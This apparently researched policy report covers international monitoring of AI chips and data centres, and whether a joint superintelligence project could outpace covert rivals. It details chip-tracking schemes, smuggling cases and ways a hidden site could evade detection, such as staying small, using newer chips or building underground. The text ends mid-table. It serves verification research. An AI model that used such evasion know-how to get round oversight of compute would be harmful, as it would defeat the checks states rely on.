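# Monitoring advanced AI projects worldwide, and whether a joint project could outpace secret rivals

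## The question, its origin and the argument in outline

Several researchers and policy groups have proposed that states limit the development of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI), or pursue it together, instead of racing one another. Their proposals cover systems up to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet. People who expect one soon fear that its makers would lose control of it, or that whoever controlled it would have more power than anyone should have.

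All of these proposals face the objection that someone would cheat. Suppose the United States and China agree to slow down, but China continues in a secret facility. The United States has then weakened its position without becoming safer, because China builds the dangerous system anyway. A government that expects this will not sign, or will sign and keep a secret programme as insurance. So an agreement is worth little unless each party can be fairly sure that it would notice a violation in time to act, or that a violator working in secret would not build such a system first.

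In this report, a monitoring regime is the set of agreed rules, inspections, devices and intelligence work that states use to check each other's AI projects. A covert project is one run in secret, either in breach of an agreement or outside it. A joint project is AI development that several states run or govern together, either as one organisation or as linked national projects under common rules. A project's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the project's current capability.

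### Where the question comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question in roughly its present form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 5 he considers whether governments would see a breakthrough coming. He expected intelligence agencies to start watching AI researchers once respected scientists thought superintelligence might be near, and states to nationalise any project on their soil that looked close. He thought the difficulty of monitoring would depend on its purpose. An agency that only wanted to know who was ahead could concentrate on a handful of the best-resourced projects, but stopping all unauthorised work would be far harder because many small groups and individuals can make at least some progress. Bostrom believed that AI research required no more than a personal computer, so he pictured agencies mostly watching people, who leave trails of papers, degrees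 and correspondence. A team that hid from the start behind an ordinary software business would be harder to spot, and he did not rule out that the agencies would miss it completely.

A little later in the same chapter, Bostrom writes that cooperation between states is more likely if "effective monitoring of all serious projects is feasible". But he thinks states could cooperate even without such monitoring. Many countries could join one project, and with enough resources it could have a good chance of finishing first, especially if any rival had to be "small and secretive to elude detection".

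A secret rival has to stay small only if someone is looking for it. Without monitoring, a large state could run a secret project as big as it could afford, and the joint project would have no particular advantage over it. The fallback therefore makes most sense when monitoring is good enough to catch big projects but misses small ones.

Bostrom argues that finishing first matters because the climb from human-level AI to strong superintelligence might be very fast. In his example it takes a year, with the AI doing most of the work of improving itself after the first nine months. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month point. If the climb took decades, several projects would be making it at the same time, and a six-month lead would matter very little. For comparison, he lists six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including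 the atomic bomb and the satellite launcher. The gaps between the leading power and its nearest follower ranged from about one month to five years.

Bostrom also saw obstacles to a joint project. A country confident of succeeding alone might stay out, and one that joined might take the shared findings home to a covert project of its own. In chapter 14 he therefore describes extreme security, with the scientists perhaps physically isolated and communicating with the outside world only through a single vetted channel. He judged this nearly unattainable when he wrote. The project could still be broad in that many people had a say in its aims, and in principle all of humanity could sponsor the work of one scientist. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, objected that many of these proposals assume AI will be easy to improve, and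 that a highly secretive international effort makes less sense if progress is a long, incremental slog.

### Compute, weights and algorithms

Monitoring looks more feasible now than in 2014 because the leading way of building AI turned out to require a lot of equipment.

A present-day AI model consists mainly of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how it responds. During training, computers process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the weights until the model does well. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or other work from it. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having to train it, so a thief can quickly eliminate a developer's lead.

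Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations it takes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote one of the draft agreements discussed below. MIRI's *Summary* of it reports that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. Chips come in many types, so analysts measure their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and is three to ten times that of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

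An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, working at half that speed, would take about two weeks to complete a run of 10²² FLOP, four years for 10²⁴ and forty years for 10²⁵. Training a large model within months therefore requires hundreds or thousands of chips.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut it about sevenfold. Algorithmic progress is harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count, because a better method may fit in a few pages of text. It also makes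 any chips the inspectors have missed more useful.

### Two current proposals

After 2014, the focus of monitoring proposals shifted from people towards hardware. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) still discussed only general options, such as central control over a dangerous technology or a regime that detects its destructive use early enough to stop it. The main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. The two most detailed current proposals are both based on control of chips.

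In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team (Scher and colleagues) published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and supervision for runs above 10²², and leave smaller ones alone. The ceiling for post-training (further training of an existing model) would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips in one place would have to move the chips into monitored facilities, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Because better algorithms could undo a limit on compute, states would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. They would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions,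 and keep cyber or military action as a last resort. The halt could end once researchers had a record, over years, of solving alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and a globally monitored project was developing AI with due caution.

*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a year-by-year scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. It recommends a verified deal to advance slowly; in the scenario, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side may audit. Existing companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise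 in step. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI about as able as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he added that the parties should destroy the newly built data centres if the deal collapses, so that nobody starts the next race with extra compute.

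No state has signed either proposal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. Plan A puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

### The argument as a set of premises

Behind both proposals, and behind Bostrom's fallback, stands an argument with eight premises.

1. Dangerous AI projects need large, visible inputs. A leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. It also takes rare expertise: Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research.

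2. Governments can count those inputs. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. New chips therefore pass through few hands. Chips that buyers already own are harder to trace.

3. States can find hidden sites. They would combine sales records, data on power consumption, intelligence work, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

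4. Inspectors can check declared data centres, meaning those that their owners have reported to the regime and opened to its checks. They have to tell inference on an approved model from the training of a new one, preferably without learning the owner's secrets.

5. Research on small hardware does not defeat the scheme. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers who publish freely will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest machines. Plan A's authors would hold algorithmic progress down and let compute grow, because, as one of them argues in *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not.

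6. States will consent to the regime and enforce it. They have to let rivals into sensitive facilities, and then act when an inspector or a spy reports a breach.

7. What stays hidden is too small to win. Plan A's authors believe that governments could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

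8. A joint project can turn its resources into a lasting lead. It has to use its chips well and keep its weights and methods from leaking, and sceptics expect any international body to be slow.

The argument can survive the failure of some of these premises. Counting chips, finding hidden sites and checking declared ones are ways to catch a violator. If a violator escapes detection, the weakness of a small rival and the lead of the joint project still offer protection. But both safeguards depend on advanced AI needing large inputs, on small-scale research having limits, and on states giving their consent.

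Made-up numbers illustrate how much this matters. If each of the eight premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, all eight would hold 43 per cent of the time. If either successful detection or a working backstop were enough, the figure would rise to 69 per cent. Lowering the confidence that states can find hidden sites from 90 to 50 per cent would then reduce the total only from 69 to 65 per cent, while the same cut to the premise that dangerous projects need large inputs would reduce it to 38 per cent. The premises are not independent, because a better algorithm would make hidden sites smaller, harder to find and more capable, so the true odds are probably worse than this calculation suggests. Still, the possibility that powerful AI stops needing much hardware deserves more worry than the possibility that inspectors miss a hidden site.

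### Technical possibility, political possibility and perfection

People who argue about monitoring often treat three questions as one: whether it is technically possible, whether states would accept it, and whether it has to be perfect.

On the technical side, Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it immediately, though they concede that advances in AI could weaken it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also sees workable approaches, but he expects some activities to face both technical and political barriers. For example, he sees severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile devices that use AI in sensitive domains such as weapons. The two kinds of barrier affect each other, since research that makes checks cheaper and less threatening to a state's secrets also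 makes an agreement easier to reach.

Even perfect inspection could only establish whether the parties were keeping a deal, and they would still have to find terms that each would accept. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. This seems a fair criticism of anyone who treats verification as the whole problem.

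Whether monitoring has to be perfect depends on what a hidden project could do with its chips, and the two proposals differ on this more than their similar mechanisms suggest. Under Plan A, the declared projects keep advancing for most of the period. A covert project would have to overtake them, so its share of the world's compute matters a great deal, and a regime that misses one or two per cent may be good enough. The pause planned for the mid-2030s would remove some of that protection while it lasted. Under MIRI's halt, the declared projects stop advancing from the start, so a covert project can progress slowly as long as it succeeds before it is discovered. A hidden stock of chips that is tolerable under Plan A could therefore defeat a halt that lasts for decades, which is why Scher and colleagues stress the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total.

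## Counting the world's AI chips

The number of chips that would escape a monitoring regime depends first on how well states can count existing chips. Chips are easier to count than methods or people, since a leading project needs thousands of them and few firms can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the necessity of compute first among the technical arguments for checking AI developers through their hardware. States could control where chips go, which mostly requires good record-keeping, or they could build controls into the chips themselves.

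*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats counting new chips and counting existing ones as separate problems. If the regime records every new chip at the factory, it has to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Nobody can add to the hidden stock afterwards, and the chips in it typically last only a few years.

### Following new chips from the factory

An AI chip starts as a design, usually at a firm that owns no factory. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei all design AI chips. Inspectors at these firms would read each firm's order books, which record how many chips it has ordered, from which factory, and for whom.

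The factory uses light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced circuits need ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors would count the machines at this stage and track each one to the factory that bought it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is stricter about this equipment than about chips. Members could sell chips to one another by default, but transferring chip-making equipment would need the consent of every state on the governing council. Without this rule, a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry under its protection, and then leave with factories that can make chips for many years.

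The next stage is fabrication, where TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made using versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants run. Inspectors at those plants could count the wafers going in and the dies (individual processors cut from a wafer) coming out. The same process is also used for other products, such as smartphone chips, but AI chips are easy to recognise by their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices and the large amount of fast memory attached to them.

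That memory, called high-bandwidth memory, comes from three firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors can use it to make a second, independent count, because each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks. They can compare the two counts at the packaging stage, where a factory joins the dies and the memory into finished chips. TSMC dominates packaging too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale or yield. If far more dies and memory go into a packaging plant than come out as chips or scrap, inspectors know that some are missing.

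A count of AI chips should include their parts as well as finished chips. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Huawei stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before American restrictions on them took effect. A count that started with finished chips would have missed this stock.

Companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo then build the chips into servers and ship them to customers. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would follow each chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Every member would keep a register of how many chips it had, listing their types, locations, serial numbers and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction,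 so an owner could not hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap total production to keep members from building up a surplus.

All of this looks feasible up to the packaging plant. Scher and colleagues admit that a chip is harder to identify from the outside than a missile, but there are few sites to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. If simpler chips became good enough for dangerous work, a secret factory might become possible, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the computing site it supplied. Chips are harder to track after packaging, when they pass to many server makers, brokers and buyers, and a thief or a dishonest dealer can divert them.

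Plan A would make chip factories, large buyers and data centres register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Critics object that this amounts to a surveillance state. Scott Alexander disagrees in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compares the plan to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, and guesses that it would make the chip industry more annoying to work in than about 95 per cent of American industries, up from about half. He also points out that in January 2026 the US government began requiring chipmakers to check their customers, and their customers' customers, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Plan A would not register consumer devices unless their production roughly doubled.

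### Tracing the chips that already exist

Millions of AI chips were made before anyone kept a register of them. To find these chips, Scher and colleagues would start with a legal duty to report every cluster above their limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Investigators would then compare the reports with chip designers', server makers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years. A company that bought 2,000 chips and declared 1,200 would have to explain the difference. Even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales records, which would expose fewer commercial secrets than reading all of them.

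Governments would use other methods to count chips that have changed owners since the first sale. They could pay owners to hand over chips, including broken ones that someone might repair. They could also watch the repair trade and pose as buyers or sellers on the black market. An update to a chip's built-in software could make it report its location, but owners could refuse the update, and a capable state could probably defeat it.

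Authorities would start with the largest clusters, monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 within 10 days, and those above 100 within 100 days. Smaller clusters, down to the limit of 16, would take up to two years. Most of the world's AI chips sit in a few large facilities, so the regime would cover most of the compute almost immediately. The agreement itself gives states 120 days to find and register everything, but two years seems more believable for the small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the agreement did too little about training spread over scattered hardware, a problem that belongs with research on small machines.

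Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites a total of 20 million H100-equivalents from the same group. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, in which case the search would miss something like a million, or 5 per cent of the total.

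The last step is a judgement with no calculation behind it. Researchers working from public information reached 78 per cent, and governments that can demand sales records should do much better. But they could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

*Plan A* is much more optimistic. Its figure of 98.5 per cent, which Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A*, would leave 1.5 per cent of existing chips missing. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes more of the underlying estimate, which concerns a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It gives an 80 per cent chance that such an effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Alexander's 1.5 per cent is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the estimate. The median diversion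 is still large, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the scenario has roughly 200 million in the world by the start of 2029. One author adds that this figure does not account for any later detection.

These percentages are shares of the world's compute. Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit. That is a much stronger claim, because ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's compute at only a little over an eighth. If China hid 1.4 per cent of the world's total, it would be hiding about a tenth of its own.

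Much of the optimism rests on how concentrated AI chips are. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. But few owners have had a reason to hide chips so far, and some might spread theirs out if they saw a deal coming. A member of MIRI's team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape, which is about 0.05 to 2.5 per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

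### What has leaked so far

American export controls offer a test of these guesses. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have brought them in anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the smuggled total, about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

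The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analysts chose a range of plausible values for each number they did not know, and a computer repeatedly drew a value from each range and calculated the total. They did this twice, once from each end of the smuggling route.

At the export end, the analysts collected indictments and press reports about chips that had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Most of the uncertainty comes from this last step. They assumed that investigators had uncovered about a quarter of the trade, and treated anything from 10 to 80 per cent as plausible (one of their notes gives 60 per cent as the upper end). As a simplified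 example, suppose 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China. The total would be 600,000 if those were a quarter of the trade, 1.5 million if they were a tenth, and about 190,000 if they were four-fifths. The assumption of a quarter draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is weak evidence for such an important number, although it is hard to see what would be better.

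On the Chinese side, the analysts multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. The simulation allowed for 38 to 150 dealers that year, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added a margin for buyers who arrange their own imports.

The estimate from the export end had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate from the Chinese end had a median of 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results, giving more weight to the export end. Its analysts note that this method narrows the interval and raises the median. Some cases also appear in both estimates. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

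Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS (2025) calls this an extrapolation from known cases. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the Chinese side of its estimate. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced one large case.

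That case accounts for half of the known total on Epoch AI's list. The US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release, describes charges against three men, including a co-founder of an American server manufacturer that Epoch AI identifies as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use, and that the company sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. When the manufacturer's compliance staff came to check, the conspirators allegedly showed them thousands of dummy servers and later prepared some of the dummies for a Commerce Department visit. The law presumes the defendants innocent.

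If the charges are true, a chip register needs more than paperwork and serial numbers, because the conspirators could falsify the paperwork and relabel the chips. An inspector who asked to see the machines running would have been much harder to fool.

The second large case on Epoch AI's list involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's check found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, though nobody has shown that they went to China. Together, Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost nine-tenths of the known total. Smuggling may be this concentrated, or investigators may just be noticing the biggest schemes.

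C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in customs data from 2023 to 2025. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, and were worth about $13.4 million, around half a per cent of the orders in the Supermicro case. C4ADS also found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, as part of larger contracts with obscure suppliers. It considers its totals almost certainly too low. Public trade records can evidently reveal smuggling routes, but they are a poor measure of how much gets through.

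### What smuggling predicts about a shared regime

Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is 1.4 to 8 per cent of the world's stock, based on the count of 20.2 million. Plan A's upper estimate of what China could hide is about equal to the low end of that interval. If a shared regime leaked as badly as the export controls have, Plan A's estimate would be much too low.

Leakage would probably be lower under a shared regime. Only one side enforces the current export controls. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and dealers there advertise online, so chips that have escaped American control are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese state. If both sides enforced the rules, the Chinese police would be looking for those dealers too. Most of the smuggled chips probably belong to companies and institutes that want to use AI and have no interest in a secret superintelligence project,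 so many owners would presumably declare them if the law required it.

A shared regime would also give buyers less reason to smuggle, because Chinese companies could buy chips for monitored use, whereas the export controls deny them the best ones altogether. A member of MIRI's team expects a strong legal market to remain under its agreement, and expects governments to pursue smugglers much as they pursue traffickers in materials for weapons of mass destruction.

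The export controls have not been a very determined attempt either. The United States never tracked chips from the factory to their final site. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, a stronger chip than any it had allowed before (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judges the new licences difficult to audit and enforce. It adds that the easiest way for restricted buyers to get high-end compute is now to rent it from data centres abroad, which is often legal. A register of chip locations would cover the chips in those data centres, because it counts chips wherever they are installed.

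But a shared regime has to deal with a more capable opponent than today's chip smugglers, who are mostly merchants. Under an agreement, everyone would worry about cheating by a government, which controls its own customs service, police and company records. Chinese help would be very valuable against private smugglers but worthless against a project run by the Chinese state, and the same goes for American help and an American project. Scher and colleagues recognise that a state can keep chips off the register by deliberately undermining its own search, and they rely on foreign intelligence and short-notice inspections to find those chips.

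So the smuggling record probably overstates private leakage after a deal, and it is little help in estimating what a state could hide. It is most useful for understanding the period before a deal. The paper trail for chips that vanish now ends with a front company in Southeast Asia, and that company may be dissolved by the time investigators start looking in 2029. A government that expects to sign can also buy chips in advance. Each year without records of where chips go makes the eventual count less reliable. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want states to start tracking chips and studying smuggling routes before there is any agreement. IFP recommends that the American export-control bureau at least keep track of where US chips are sold.

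Countries that stay outside a regime are a lesser problem. Members would refuse by default to sell them chips or chip-making equipment, and MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, factories and cloud access could contain them.

### China's own chips

Sales records from Nvidia and TSMC cannot account for all the AI chips in China, because Chinese companies also design and make their own. ChinaTalk's analyst estimated each source of China's compute separately.

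| Source | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague reached nearly the same total by working backwards from the compute that China's AI models need. About half of the compute located inside China is Chinese-made. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that half, with around 1.25 million chips. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and at least half a dozen smaller designers supply the rest.

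The analyst trusts these domestic figures more than the smuggling figures because the domestic ones come from company reports. The main doubt is whether the chips perform as well as their makers claim, which nobody outside China has tested thoroughly. A register would need an agreed figure for how many H100s a Huawei chip equals, because limits such as 16 H100-equivalents can't be applied to Huawei chips without one.

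The United States cannot count chips made in China on its own. It can demand records from Nvidia and press TSMC for them, but it has no such power over Huawei or over SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer. Only an agreement would put foreign inspectors in those factories, where they could learn more about Chinese production than export controls will ever reveal. A covert Chinese project would also most naturally get its chips from these factories. The designer, the manufacturer and the inspectors' official escorts would all answer to the same government, and no foreign seller would hold a matching record. A diversion that began before inspectors arrived would be especially hard to reconstruct.

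China's government would have a similar worry on a larger scale. An American count that missed 1 per cent of China's compute would leave out about 28,000 H100-equivalents, while a count that missed 1 per cent of the rest of the world's would leave out about 170,000, mostly in chips designed by American companies.

Scher and colleagues think monitoring chip production is feasible, but they treat China's emerging supply chain as a caveat. They propose halting production at any plant that inspectors cannot monitor. China would lose little from such a halt while it has few factories and its companies still want Nvidia's chips. As Chinese production grows, China will have more to lose and inspectors will have more plants to monitor.

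## Finding a hidden data centre

Chips missing from the register still have to run somewhere, so a state that suspected its rival of hiding some would look for the building that held them. Its chance of finding the site depends on how large the site is, how long it operates, and how much access the searchers have.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning signs that are early as well as reliable, so that other states learn of a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. If a site has a 50 per cent chance of discovery each year, spread evenly over the months, the chance is about 6 per cent in a single month and 88 per cent over three years. A thousand H100s running at half speed would need only 23 days for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Searchers would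 probably miss a single run of that kind, but they would have much better odds of finding a project that needed years of research, which Plan A expects a covert project to need.

Investigators can search for a hidden data centre without the suspected state's permission, using methods such as satellites, espionage and the analysis of trade data. Arms-control specialists call these methods national technical means. Inspections and most uses of the state's electricity records require its consent.

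### Buildings, heat and electricity

One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A site of that size usually needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images.

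According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts also look for very large halls with flat, often pale roofs, surrounded by electrical substations, evenly spaced rows of backup generators, and clusters of cooling towers with big circular fans. Images taken over time can also show construction progress, and at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee they contradicted parts of the official account. But the study concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. Satellites also cannot photograph the chips inside. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity partly from its cooling equipment, and it says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate.

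Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these signs weaken as a data centre gets smaller. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. It probably needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on such a small building. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

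The evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts comes from a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better tools than an outside researcher. On the other hand, the program's success with larger sites doesn't show how many factories and warehouses it would mistake for data centres.

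Infrared cameras can detect the heat from a data centre that is hidden from view. Wasil and colleagues consider this promising because so much heat is hard to mask, although a state could weaken the signal by building underground or moving the heat elsewhere. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but they show only the outside of a building. They also need access to the airspace, which a state hiding a data centre can refuse.

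Electricity records offer a partly separate check. A data centre uses roughly the same power day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. Scher and colleagues add that states can share electricity data with an international body more readily than most intelligence, because it is less sensitive. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A site with its own generators would not show up in the grid's records, and the suspected government may control the utility that keeps them.

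All of these signs come from power and heat, and newer chips need less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite a roughly 1.6-fold annual improvement in performance per watt. At that rate, chips three years newer than the H100 do about four times as much work per watt, so a 10-megawatt site could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Estimates based on the H100 will become too optimistic as states acquire newer chips they could hide.

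Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, would reveal little about the training itself. Most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the site, and a careful operator can reduce or disguise the rest. Intercepted messages between the people who run or supply the project might be more useful. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help detect an underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

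### Records and people

Searchers can also work from documents. Epoch AI keeps a public database of the largest AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it had identified held only 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, although Epoch AI had traced 78 per cent to an owner. Governments could close much of this gap by demanding addresses from the owners. The rest would be harder to close. Epoch AI says in the 404 Media article that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute.

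Customs and bank records may point to a site that nobody has photographed. If a region imports far more AI hardware than its declared data centres need, inspectors have a reason to look there. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could report unusually large purchases, as they already report suspected money laundering. These records are least useful against a state that makes its own chips or uses old ones. Buyers can also use shell companies to conceal their identity.

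The people who build and run a secret data centre could also expose it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build. Workers on a secret project would not all have to know its purpose, but many would notice something. As an illustration, if 1,000 people know enough to expose a site and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With 50 such people, it is 5 per cent.

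Real insiders are not independent in this way, since a state can select loyal staff and watch all of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say it is unclear how effective a whistleblower programme would be, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. However, states could start one quickly, without new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. An engineer on a secret state project would risk much more than a banker does, and might have no safe way to contact an inspector. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person, so that staff do not have to make the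 first approach.

Espionage can work even when a state does not let its employees talk. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but hard to separate from noise and disinformation, which makes human sources more important. It also warns that counter-intelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign case officers will operate. It is hard to tell which effect will be larger.

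### How small a site searchers could find

Koopmanschap and Barten rated four groups of detection methods against sites of four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. The ratings below are for sites that nobody is deliberately hiding.

| Method | Access needed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
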